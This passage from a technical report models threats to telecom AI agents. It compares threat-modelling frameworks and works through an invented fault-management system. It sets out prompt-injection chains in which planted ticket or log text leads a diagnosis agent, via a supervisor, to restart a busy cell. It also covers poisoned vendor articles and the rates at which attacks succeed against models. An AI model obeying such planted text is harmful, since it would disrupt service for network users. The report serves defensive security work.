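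The lists also get long. The business system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The usual chart assigns six threat types to each process, three to each data store or data flow and two to each external entity, so an analyst would have to consider 166 combinations of element and threat type. *TRACE* (2026) counts this growth among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with the lack of a built-in way to rank risks. It also objects that the six types do not identify who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action.

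### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), a method for modelling threats to systems of AI agents. The analyst sorts the system's components into seven layers, checks each layer against a list of typical threats, looks for attacks that cross layers, and ranks the results by likelihood and impact.

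| Layer | In the invented network | Part of the ticket threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The agents' language models | The ticket misleads the diagnosis agent's model |
| 2. Data operations | Ticket system, telemetry store, knowledge base | The false ticket sits among genuine ones |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Agent software, MCP and A2A | A valid A2A message carries the false report |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers that run the agents | None |
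| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and the engineer's dashboard | Every step looks normal |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins and access rules | The RAN agent's login allows any restart |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Cooperation between the four agents | The supervisor pursues a repair nobody needs |

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) is an example of a completed threat model. For each threat, it lists the underlying vulnerability, the attack route, a risk rating and mitigations. For example, it rates the injection of malicious content into A2A messages as high risk and recommends signatures, input validation and content filters.

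MAESTRO directs the analyst to the model and the monitoring, which are easy to leave out of a data-flow diagram. But it splits the ticket threat into even more pieces than STRIDE does, and analysts disagree about which layers the pieces belong in. Huang and Habler list malicious message content under layers 1, 2 and 3, while Bishop Fox puts a hostile reply from an outside service under layer 7. Bishop Fox's article also puts an agent's excessive permissions under layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. Two teams could therefore find the same weaknesses but report different numbers of threats per layer.

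### OWASP's lists of agent threats

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes separate top-ten lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) lists the ten risks for agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP also has a longer catalogue of threats, with guides to preventing them.

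An analyst decides which risks apply to the system and looks up the recommended defences. The false ticket is clearly goal hijacking, and it also involves tool misuse and insecure communication between agents. These names are easier to interpret than "tampering", so an analyst who is new to agents is more likely to think of the threat.

However, an analyst can't tell from the list whether a customer's words can reach the restart tool, because that depends on how the operator has connected its agents. Schneider considers an entry that just reads "prompt injection" a starting point, since the analyst still has to work out how the injected text could spread through planning, memory, tools and other agents.

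### MITRE's catalogues of known techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do. ATT&CK distinguishes tactics, an attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. ATLAS applies the same idea to AI systems, and FiGHT (5G Hierarchy of Threats) to 5G networks. MITRE launched FiGHT with the US Department of Defense (MITRE, 2022).

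To build a threat model from these catalogues, the analyst writes down the steps of a possible attack and looks for a known technique that matches each one. For the false ticket, the analyst can look up the initial prompt injection in ATLAS and what an attacker could finally do to the radio network in FiGHT. The analyst has to use the operator's own design to work out the middle of the attack, where the supervisor accepts the diagnosis agent's output.

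FiGHT labels every technique as theoretical, demonstrated in a proof of concept, or observed in a real attack. MITRE acknowledges in its description of the catalogue that only a minority have been observed in real attacks. A match in FiGHT may therefore mean only that researchers consider an attack possible. An operator could use the labels when deciding which threats to handle first.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 52.8% for ATLAS. OWASP's work had direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5% of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8%. The scores rate the documents' contents, not how many threats an analyst would find by using them.

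### Attack trees and scenarios

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps needed to reach it. Schneider suggests writing the goal as an "evil user story", which names the attacker, what they want and why. Here, a person with access only to the web form wants the operator to restart a healthy cell so that people nearby lose service. The tree could look like this:

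- A healthy cell restarts. **All** of these must happen:
  - The attacker's text reaches the diagnosis agent, **either** in a ticket **or** in the log of a failed login.
  - The agent reports a fault, **either** because it believes false evidence **or** because it follows an instruction.
  - The supervisor accepts the report and orders a restart.
  - The restart tool carries out the command.

This keeps the threat in one piece and shows where a defence would do the most good. Let qᵢ be the chance that step i succeeds once the earlier steps have. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

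P = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

Suppose that an attacker's text always reaches the diagnosis agent, the agent produces a false report 30% of the time, the supervisor accepts 80% of these reports, and the tool executes every command. Each ticket then has a 24% chance of causing a restart. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who files ten tickets has about a 94% chance of causing at least one restart. A filter that halves the diagnosis agent's error rate lowers this only to about 72%. A gate that blocks restarts of busy cells brings the chance that the tool executes the command close to zero, regardless of how the text got in.

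The percentages are invented, and real attempts on the same model would not be independent. An operator can still use the tree without reliable numbers, because it shows that every route passes through the restart tool.

To find the chains, Schneider follows hostile input through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. In one of his examples, which is similar to the ticket threat, a customer's support request misleads an agent that sorts requests, a second agent passes on the false context, and a third changes an account without authorisation. Each agent does its normal job, so monitoring them separately shows nothing wrong.

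In *The Agentic Kill Chain*, Piccardo, Italiano and Martino divide attacks on systems of agents into four phases: hostile content enters an agent's context, corrupts its reasoning, spreads through other agents and finally has an effect in the world. They demonstrate the method on a constructed case of financial fraud.

Attack trees and scenarios cover an attacker's goal only if somebody thinks of it first. A team that writes scenarios only about outages will miss that the diagnosis agent can leak customers' addresses to the vendor. Schneider therefore checks his finished scenarios against MAESTRO's layers.

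### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

Proponents of several newer methods claim that STRIDE is inadequate for agents. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it doesn't cover attacks on machine-learning models, autonomous behaviour or interactions between agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, similarly criticises STRIDE and OWASP's lists for leaving out the agent's reasoning.

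Schneider gives the most detailed argument. He uses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker extract data by sending an email, without the victim having to click on anything. The argument has four premises:

1. Analysts apply STRIDE to one component at a time.
2. In an attack on agents, every component may be working as designed, with valid logins and permitted tool calls.
3. The harm comes from the meaning of a text as it passes between components, and that meaning can persist in memory.
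4. None of the six threat types describes text that changes an agent's goal.

A STRIDE review could therefore approve every part of a system that is open to attack.

The first premise describes a habit that analysts can change. *TRACE* mentions an established variant in which analysts examine interactions instead of single elements. Schneider accepts that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would reveal the problem, and he presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling.

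The second premise is true, but the attack still falls under STRIDE as elevation of privilege. An attacker can elevate privilege without breaking a login, and here does so by using a false ticket to make the RAN agent a confused deputy.

A better diagram can address the other two premises. It should show the prompt as a data flow into the model, the agent's memory as a data store, and each delegated task as a flow that may cross a trust boundary. A ticket that alters the agent's goal or memory is then a case of tampering. SAS's *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) makes the same point about goals, since two connected agents might align theirs with each other and depart from their original tasks. To model this properly, the analyst has to mark the exchange on the connection between the agents. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) adapts the definitions of all six threat types to apply them to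 language-model systems.

Bishop Fox argues that AI breaks the assumption that components have fixed roles, because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. An analyst can draw these roles separately, but each added element makes the list of threats longer. STRIDE also has no natural category for mistakes that nobody caused on purpose, such as a misread log that leads to the same restart. A variant from the Cloud Security Alliance adds two categories, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and the second would cover the misread log. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a single category for attacks specific to agents.

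STRIDE's categories can describe most attacks on agents, so the claim that it fails outright is too strong. But assigning a known attack to a category is easier than using the category to discover an unknown one. Experiments are needed to determine whether analysts who use STRIDE miss more threats.

### Comparisons on the same system

The closest test so far involves the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced to let shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied deployments of AP2 that also use A2A and sometimes MCP. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to AP2, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to perform a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol. STRIDE-GPT listed 124 threats, which a second language model compared with the MAESTRO list.

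| Kind of threat | On the MAESTRO list | Fully found by STRIDE-GPT | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated meaning | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misused authority | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and sources of trust | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reused or inconsistent transaction state | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT found two thirds of the threats at least partly, and none that were missing from the MAESTRO list. It did well on misused authority, the category closest to a customer causing a restart. It did worst on accountability, even though one of STRIDE's six types, repudiation, covers such threats.

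The result doesn't show that MAESTRO is better by a third, because the comparison used MAESTRO's own threat list as the standard, so MAESTRO could not miss any threat. Researchers compiled that list, while the STRIDE side consisted of a single automated run per design. Aviv and colleagues checked the matches by hand, but not the verdicts that STRIDE-GPT had missed a threat. Two outside experts confirmed that the 16 threats recorded as missed were valid and distinct, but this doesn't establish that STRIDE-GPT missed them.

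The same study tested whether experts agree on how serious a threat is. Eight people rated threats from the list with a published scoring system, and their ratings matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. STRIDE does not rank threats, so teams that use it could add such a score.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods designed for generative AI on one company's system, in which language models process customers' emails and write market reports. They checked the results against OWASP's top ten for language-model applications, nine of which applied to the system. The method that drew on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four, including prompt injection. None of the three identified excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. If these results held for the false ticket,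 two of the methods might flag the text, but all three would overlook the ungated restart tool.

This is weak evidence against STRIDE itself. The method that missed prompt injection combined STRIDE with a list of attacks on older kinds of machine learning, and a more recent list might have included prompt injection. The study covered one system and did not include MAESTRO. Seven of the company's developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with software support, but they had read a report on the methods without using them.

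Another problem with automated comparisons is that language models may classify threats unreliably. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models, in 52 configurations, on sorting 5G threats into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Human comparisons are weakened because the reference answer is often one expert's work, as *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes.

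There appears to be no published study in which human analysts apply STRIDE, MAESTRO, OWASP's lists and attack trees to the same system of agents, in telecom or elsewhere. Until there is one, an operator has little reason to rely on a single method. It could draw a data-flow diagram that includes prompts, memory and delegation, apply STRIDE to it, check the result against OWASP's list for agents, and build attack trees for the few threats that could cause an outage.

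### Threat modelling for AI in the RAN

Work on the radio access network (RAN) has so far concentrated on older machine-learning models rather than agents. *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written with Nokia, combines STRIDE and OWASP's guidance with LINDDUN, a method for privacy threats. The analyst lists the assets, describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and goes through a library of attacks adapted to the RAN. The library covers evasion attacks, which feed a trained model misleading input; poisoning attacks, which corrupt its training; and privacy attacks, which extract information from it.

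The framework covers predictive models in a physical base station. Such a model can forecast traffic so that the network can switch off quiet cells and save energy. In an evasion attack, someone might falsify measurements so that the model predicts little traffic and the network switches off a busy cell. Kumar leaves generative models and cloud-based networks to future work.

The false ticket therefore falls outside the framework. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* points out that a traffic forecaster takes a fixed set of numbers as input. This means an attacker can't mislead it with false text. It also doesn't delegate work or choose tools. Researchers are already designing the systems that Kumar left out. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* describes ORION, which uses a language model and MCP to turn operators' requests into network policies, and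 MobiLLM, a set of agents that respond to security threats in O-RAN.

Kumar's framework will remain useful once networks adopt agents, because many agents will depend on predictive models, as those in the AgentxGCore experiment did for traffic forecasts. An attacker who fooled the forecasting model could make the agents start or stop network functions without sending them any text. The analyst would have to draw the forecast as a data flow from the forecasting model to the agents, then apply Kumar's attack library to the forecasting model and a method designed for agents to everything downstream.

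## A worked threat model of a fault-management system

The invented operator's full threat model covers the four agents and their tools as first specified, plus the propose-commit gate in front of all six write tools. It leaves out the vendor's support agent and the stadium company's intents.

The workflow follows the NGMN Alliance's fault-management scenario, which can start either when a customer's ticket or the OSS reports an outage, or when an agent inside the radio or core network escalates a fault it can't repair. The operator has to model both starting points, because filtering tickets doesn't protect an investigation that began with an alarm. The scenario ends with the agents verifying that service has recovered. Some repairs also need a technician on site, so a false report could waste a technician's time even if no settings change.

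### Assets and attackers

Bilal and colleagues list three main assets besides the secrets in logs and tickets: an accurate picture of the network, the integrity of changes (what was applied, where and why), and the staff's ability to diagnose and act. For this operator, the first depends on the telemetry store and the ticket history. The second covers the radio and traffic settings and the protected log of who changed them. The third is mostly engineers' time, which an attacker can use up without touching the network. The operator adds the services its customers would miss, starting with emergency calls.

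The survey describes an attacker as

Θ = (C, G, S)

where C is what the attacker can do, G is the goal and S is the set of surfaces within reach. A customer who wants to black out a cell can write a ticket or attempt to log in with a chosen username, so S consists of the ticket system and the website's logs. Someone inside the vendor's systems can rewrite articles and tool descriptions. A thief with the RAN agent's login can send drafts to the gate without deceiving a model. Someone who controls a base station can falsify its readings, which both the diagnosis agent and the gate use.

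A threat model should also name the attackers it doesn't cover. This one excludes anybody who can rewrite the gate's rules or its log. In *NetInjectBench*, too, the attacker can't alter approval records or the gate's code. None of the controls below would stop a dishonest administrator, so the operator also needs ordinary controls on its own administrators.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

Information moves through the system as follows.

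1. A ticket or an alarm reaches the diagnosis agent.
2. The agent queries the telemetry store, old tickets and the vendor's knowledge base, and their replies enter its context window.
3. It sends a report to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor assigns tasks to the RAN agent and the core agent.
5. These agents send drafts to the gate, which fetches its own readings from the telemetry store.
6. The gate releases approved changes to the network.
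7. New measurements return to the telemetry store, and the diagnosis agent checks whether service has recovered.

Bilal and colleagues divide a fault-management system into four zones: untrusted inputs, semi-trusted stores of evidence, privileged tools, and the checks that the model must not be able to bypass. Tickets and the vendor's articles are untrusted, and the write tools are privileged. The telemetry store spans two zones. Its traffic counters are semi-trusted, but the usernames in its login records are untrusted because they come from strangers, so the trust boundary runs between fields of the same database.

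Step 5 contains another boundary, because the gate belongs to the most trusted zone but takes its readings from a less trusted one. A diagram that shows only commands flowing towards the network would omit this boundary.

### Eight threats

| Threat | Entry point | Path | Consequence | Main control | Measurable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Ticket, or username in a failed login | Diagnosis agent → supervisor → RAN agent | A busy cell restarts | Gate checks live traffic | Share of planted restart requests that the gate allows |
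| Misread log, no attacker | Genuine but ambiguous log entry | Diagnosis agent → supervisor → RAN agent | A busy cell restarts | Gate checks live traffic | Needless restart requests per 1,000 replayed faults |
| Compromised supplier | Rewritten article on a common alarm | Same wrong advice at every site → small tilt changes, each within limits | Coverage weakens in many towns on one day | Operator's own reviewed copy; network-wide cap on changes | Cells changed in simulation before the cap takes effect |
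| Leak to the vendor | Description of a search tool's argument | Diagnosis agent copies ticket text into its search | Vendor receives customers' details | Client sends only alarm codes | Invented customer details that reach a test server |
| Stolen login | Server that runs the RAN agent | Thief sends drafts or reuses old tokens | Thief chooses which cells to disturb | Tokens valid for one change and a few minutes | Forbidden calls that succeed with old or altered tokens |
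| Falsified readings | Compromised base station | Telemetry store → gate | Gate approves a harmful restart | Comparison with neighbouring cells | Falsified readings caught, and false alarms on clean ones |
| Nationwide session move | Blank area field, by mistake or through planted text | Supervisor → core agent | All sessions move to one packet-forwarding function, which fails | Reject blank fields; cap on sessions per change | Most sessions that any test request can move |
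| Flood of tickets | Web form | Approval queue fills up | Genuine repairs wait | Cap per source; fallback to rule-based automation | Time to the first useful repair in a simulated flood |

The compromised supplier is dangerous because a rewritten article misleads the agents wherever the alarm it covers appears, and a gate that checks each change separately would pass them all. The cap therefore has to count changes across the whole network.

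The gate is involved in most rows, so the operator needs to specify it exactly. In the formula that Bilal and colleagues propose, the gate allows action a only if

Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1

Π is the operator's policy. The second condition, I, tests whether the network would still be in an acceptable state after the change, where x ⊕ a is the present state x with a applied. The third condition concerns the evidence E. For a restart near the stadium, the policy might require that the cell belongs to the task and hasn't restarted in the past hour. The second condition would require the neighbouring cells to have room for its phones, and the third would require the readings to be recent and agree with one another. A request made with a stolen login might satisfy the policy and still fail the second condition.

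### One attack path in numbers

This example uses the version of the first row with a planted username and a ticket about the same area. As in the previous section's attack tree, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but this example has a gate at the end.

- The diagnosis agent reads the planted text: 0.5.
- The model follows it and reports a false fault: 0.3.
- The supervisor passes the request on: 0.8.
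- The gate allows the restart of a busy cell, for instance because its traffic readings are out of date: 0.05.

P = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.006

An attempt therefore succeeds about once in 167 tries. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

All four inputs are assumptions, not figures from any operator's records.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent, because they all face the same model and gate. The gate's 5% could mean that each request has its own small chance of slipping through, or that 5% of cells have faulty readings at any moment and the gate lets every restart through at those cells. In the second case, if the attacker spends an afternoon on one cell, the 100 attempts succeed or fail almost as a block, and the overall chance is about 5% instead of 45%. The chance per attempt, averaged over all cells,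 is 0.006 in both cases.

The attacker may also learn from early attempts. If a few tries produce a wording that the model follows 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 further attempts succeeds rises to about 84%. If an engineer instead blocks the source after ten tickets, the chance of a success falls to about 6%.

Published tests suggest that repeated attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The attacks probably fail on some test cases however often they are repeated.

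### Changing one control at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one number in the calculation. The last column shows how the same controls handle the failure when there is no attacker. In that case, the operator runs 100,000 investigations a year, and in one out of 200 the diagnosis agent misreads genuine data and wrongly recommends restarting a busy cell, which produces 500 false reports. The supervisor passes on 400 of them, and the gate allows 20.

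| Change | Chance per attempt | Chance over 100 independent attempts | Needless restarts a year from misread logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 45% | 20 |
| Remove the gate (0.05 becomes 1) | 12% | Nearly 100% | 400 |
| Mask more log fields (0.5 becomes 0.25) | 0.3% | 26% | 20 |
| Use a model that resists injection better (0.3 becomes 0.03) | 0.06% | 6% | 20 |
| Make the supervisor check a second source (0.8 becomes 0.4) | 0.3% | 26% | 10 |
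| Make the gate stricter (0.05 becomes 0.005) | 0.06% | 6% | 2 |
| Block the source after ten attempts | 0.6% | 6% | 20 |

Three different controls each bring the attacker's chance down to 6%, because dividing any factor by ten divides the product by ten, and for small probabilities the number of attempts behaves much like another factor. The operator can't choose between them on this figure alone, but the last column shows that only the stricter gate also prevents accidental restarts. The more resistant model leaves those at 20, assuming that it is no better at interpreting logs.

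The masking row understates the risk if the attacker adapts. An attacker whose usernames no longer reach the agent can put the same claim in the ticket, which the agent always reads. That raises the first factor to 1 and the chance over 100 attempts to about 70%, which is higher than before masking. The benefit of a control on one route should be measured after the attacker has switched to the easiest remaining route.

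The same applies to the gate. Falsified traffic figures that pass the comparison with neighbouring cells would return the last factor to 1.

### Measured values for one of the steps

*NetInjectBench*, published in July 2026, comes closest to measuring the second factor on network operations. It has 80 attack scenarios in which a ticket, log, runbook or chat message contains a malicious instruction or a fake approval. The researchers ran each scenario on three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 240 attacks. Each model proposed one call to a simulated tool. The table shows how often the system carried out an unsafe action. Qwen was the most vulnerable model and Llama the least.

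| Defence | All three models | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 96.3% | 58.8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Warning repeated after the untrusted text | 21.7% | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | 48.8% | 1.3% |
| Second call to the model, without the untrusted text | 10.0% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Configuration tool blocked altogether | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
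| Gate that checks an approval record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gate let no attacks through because it allowed a configuration change only if a separate record showed an approval for that tool, device and change during an open maintenance window, and none of the attacks came with such a record. The test shows that the gate worked as designed while its records were intact. The invented operator can't simply copy this gate, because nobody approves the repair of a fault before the fault occurs. For automatic repairs, its gate has to rely on readings, which can be wrong in ways an approval record isn't.

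Larger models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from July 2026 for a general injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they also succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

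If the operator replaced the assumed 0.3 with the figure for Qwen without a defence, the chance over 100 independent attempts would be about 86%. The figure for Llama with markers would give 2.5%, and the one for Opus 5 about 0.4%. The tests used different attacks, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the models. But they show that changing one assumed input can make the same system look likely to fail or almost safe.

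The success rate of attacks on a model also depends on the environment in which it runs. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with added safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, although some still succeeded on the general benchmark. An operator can't assume that any of these rates will hold for its own tickets and logs.

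### Testing the controls

Bilal and colleagues recommend fixing the permitted tools and the policy first, listing the surfaces an attacker can reach, and then running each test case both with and without the attack. Testers should report the security results together with how well the agents did their normal work. For this operator, the tests would run on a simulated network.

The **forbidden-call rate** counts calls to tools, cells or settings that the policy rules out. The survey recommends reporting attempted and executed calls separately, because attempts reflect the agents' behaviour and executed calls show what the gate let through. In an invented test with 2,000 calls, the agents might attempt 60 forbidden ones, all of which the gate blocks. The attempted rate is then 3% and the executed rate is zero. But with the interval that *NetInjectBench* uses, no failures in only 60 forbidden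 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%, so the test can't confirm even the assumed 5%. No failures in the benchmark's 240 attacks gives an upper limit of 1.58%. To support the stricter gate's 0.5%, the operator would need the gate to block about 765 forbidden calls without a failure.

Evaluating rollback requires several measures, as an example in the survey shows. Testers make the same change 40 times in a sandbox, 20 with a hidden fault and 20 without. The system correctly rolls back 18 of the faulty changes (90%) and needlessly rolls back 2 of the healthy ones (10%). The overall rollback rate of 50% is uninformative because it depends on how many faults the testers planted.

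A rollback counts as a recovery only if it restores every old setting before the deadline. If 17 of the 18 rollbacks did so, the system recovered from 17 of the 20 harmful changes, or 85%. This measure works for changes to antenna tilt and traffic policy. A restart can't be undone, so for restarts the operator should measure how long the cell takes to carry calls again.

The operator also has to count the good repairs that its controls block. In *NetInjectBench*, blocking the configuration tool stopped all 30 properly approved changes, 10 on each of three models, although it had looked like a strong defence before that test. The gate with approval records allowed all 30. The invented operator should test a stricter gate in the same way, using real past outages in which a restart was the right repair.

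The tests should also cover the emergency stop. NGMN requires a kill switch to trigger an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs, rather than an instant halt. A hard case would be pressing it when only two of the stadium's four neighbouring cells have their new tilt. The system passes if it leaves all four with a combination of tilts that covers the area and the log records the steps it took to get there.

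### Why rare outages belong near the top

Ranking the operator's threats by likelihood alone would put the misread log, which causes 20 needless restarts a year, near the top and the nationwide session move last. If each restart cuts off 400 phones for five minutes, the yearly loss is about 670 user hours (users affected multiplied by hours without service). If the session move happens once in 50 years and cuts off 10 million customers for six hours, the loss is 60 million user hours. That averages 1.2 million a year, about 1,800 times the loss from the restarts.

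The nationwide outage would still rank above the frequent restart if the estimate of how often it happens were badly wrong. Even at once in 5,000 years, it would average 12,000 user hours a year. Multiplying likelihood and impact on a scale of 1 to 3, as the protocol comparison in an earlier section did, can't show this difference. The restart scores 3 × 1 and the outage 1 × 3, so both come out as medium risks.

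European incident reports show the same effect on a smaller scale. Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, compiled 188 significant incidents for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Cable cuts were the most frequent technical cause, with 41 incidents and 331 million lost user hours. Faulty software changes and updates caused 14% of incidents but led to 515 million lost user hours, roughly 20 million per incident compared with 8 million for a cable cut. A harmful change by an agent would probably resemble a faulty software change more than a cable cut, because one command can reach many sites at once.

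Malicious actions accounted for 15 of the incidents, and the most damaging causes among them were arson, cable cuts and cable theft, so these records provide little evidence about attacks on agents. They cover only incidents large enough to report, and one incident can have several causes. Yearly totals also vary widely, falling from 3,906 million lost user hours in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024 even though the number of incidents rose. Two years of data would be a poor basis for estimating the rarest and largest outages.

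### Replacing the assumed numbers

To estimate the first factor, the operator can extend the marker test proposed earlier for log fields by filing marked tickets about the same area and counting how often the markers reach the diagnosis agent's context window. To estimate the second, the operator has to attack its own model, with its own instructions and tools, using many wordings and trying each several times. The repeats would show how far the attempts depend on one another. Testers should be free to revise the text as they go.

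Engineers could estimate the third factor by sending false reports straight to the supervisor. For the fourth, they could replay a year of stored network states and measure how often the gate would have allowed the restart of a busy cell. They should look at the worst hours as well as the average, since an attacker can choose when to file a ticket.

Testers also need to run the whole chain. A report that has misled one model may be unusually likely to mislead the next. If so, multiplying the average rates measured for each model separately would underestimate the rate for the whole chain. For each run, the log must include the evidence the agents used, every tool call with its arguments, the proposed and executed changes, and the version of the policy in force. The operator should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or the gate's rules change.

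None of this would reveal how often nationwide outages will happen. By the usual statistical rule, the operator would have to run the system for about 150 years without a nationwide outage to show that the rate was below one in 50 years. But the operator can find out in an afternoon how many sessions a single request can move. If the limit of 5,000 sessions holds for every request the testers devise, including those with a blank area field, they can then check whether a rapid series of smaller requests gets around it.

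## Whether telecom lacks a standard security model for agents

The invented operator decided for itself which attackers to consider, where to draw trust boundaries and what counted as a pass. A supplier selling it a new RAN agent might have made different choices and still call the agent secure. Without a shared standard, operators have to question suppliers one by one. According to TelecomTV, Telenor asks its technology partners whether they use the newest AI models to look for flaws in their products, what they have found and what the findings mean for Telenor. A standard security model would settle many such questions once for the whole industry.

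### What a standard model would contain

A standard model would need an agreed list of attackers and what each can do at the start of an attack. If one supplier assumes that vendor documents are trustworthy and another doesn't, both could report that no attack succeeded, but the operator couldn't compare the results.

A standard security model would have to define where the trust boundaries lie. These can't all match the divisions between components on a network diagram, because one boundary in the fault-management system separates two fields of the same database.

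**Agent identity** has to show which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority, including when the agent belongs to another company.

**Required controls** are the minimum that every conforming system must have. "An agent shall not restart a cell unless a gate outside the model permits it" is a requirement, rather than advice like "Consider human approval", because an assessor can find that a system doesn't meet it.

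Finally, a **conformance test** should produce the same verdict in any competent laboratory, so it has to specify the attacks, the number of trials and the pass mark. If the standard left the number of trials open, an agent tested against a few dozen attacks could receive the same certificate as one tested against hundreds.

### The evidence for a gap

In August 2026 the NGMN Alliance listed twelve gaps in the industry's work on agents. The fifth is a lack of end-to-end security, identity and trust. NGMN finds that current frameworks do not define how to handle security risks specific to agents, or how to manage agents' identity and safe operation across domains. It wants a "Zero-Trust Agent Ecosystem", in which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside the network. Standards would define how agents prove their identity, obtain a licence for particular network actions, record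 their decisions and hand control back to people.

NGMN represents the operators that would run these agents, and it doesn't write standards, so it has no competing specification to promote. But it is more cautious in its detailed appendix than in its summary, writing only that current frameworks "seem not to define in great detail" how to handle prompt injection and rogue agents. NGMN adds that its review is neither exhaustive nor definitive and that some of the gaps may already have been closed. It also cites two TM Forum guides on agent security and finds broad agreement on fine-grained access control, testing before deployment, monitoring and audit logs. The unsettled questions include how to control agents that modify themselves and how to certify that an agent is trustworthy. The finding therefore supports the claim that the industry has some guidance on agent security but no complete,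 agreed framework.

GSMA's plans also suggest that telecom lacks a standard security model for agents. One of its workstreams is writing a threat-modelling playbook for them, with reusable templates and best practices, meant to build on the June 2025 white paper that introduced boundary collapse. In June 2026, GSMA still said the workstream "is creating" the playbook. It does not appear to have published the playbook since.

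Publishing a playbook would not necessarily create a binding standard either. GSMA's *FS.31 Baseline Security Controls v7.0* for mobile operators is explicitly voluntary. Operators use it to assess themselves, and GSMA does not require access to the results. A similar playbook could give the industry shared definitions of attackers and boundaries, but each operator would still judge its own compliance.

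*Securing AI in mobile networks*, from the telecom supplier Ericsson, also states that AI security standards "are to be specified" by 3GPP, the O-RAN Alliance and ETSI, the European telecom standards body. Ericsson already sells an agent-based service for automating radio networks, although these standards are unfinished.

### Specifications that already apply

The opposing case is that telecom has decades of security standards, which an agent must obey like any other software. The strength of this case depends on the status of each document. A normative specification sets requirements that a product must meet to claim conformity. It isn't law, although contracts and regulators can make it compulsory. Studies explore what a specification might contain, drafts can change or lapse, and guides offer advice.

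3GPP's 5G security specifications cover how core functions authenticate one another and how outside applications gain access. The O-RAN Alliance publishes a threat analysis, security requirements and tests for its interfaces and for the xApps and rApps that run on its controllers. All of this still applies when a language model chooses the command. The hypothetical RAN agent, which runs as an rApp, has to authenticate itself and use protected connections like any other rApp.

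These interface rules protect the restart command in transit but don't establish whether the restart is justified, so they wouldn't stop a restart prompted by the false ticket.

ETSI comes closer with TS 104 223, published in April 2025, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. But it applies to AI in any industry, so it doesn't specify which radio commands need a gate or how many subscribers one change may affect.

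### Studies and drafts on agents

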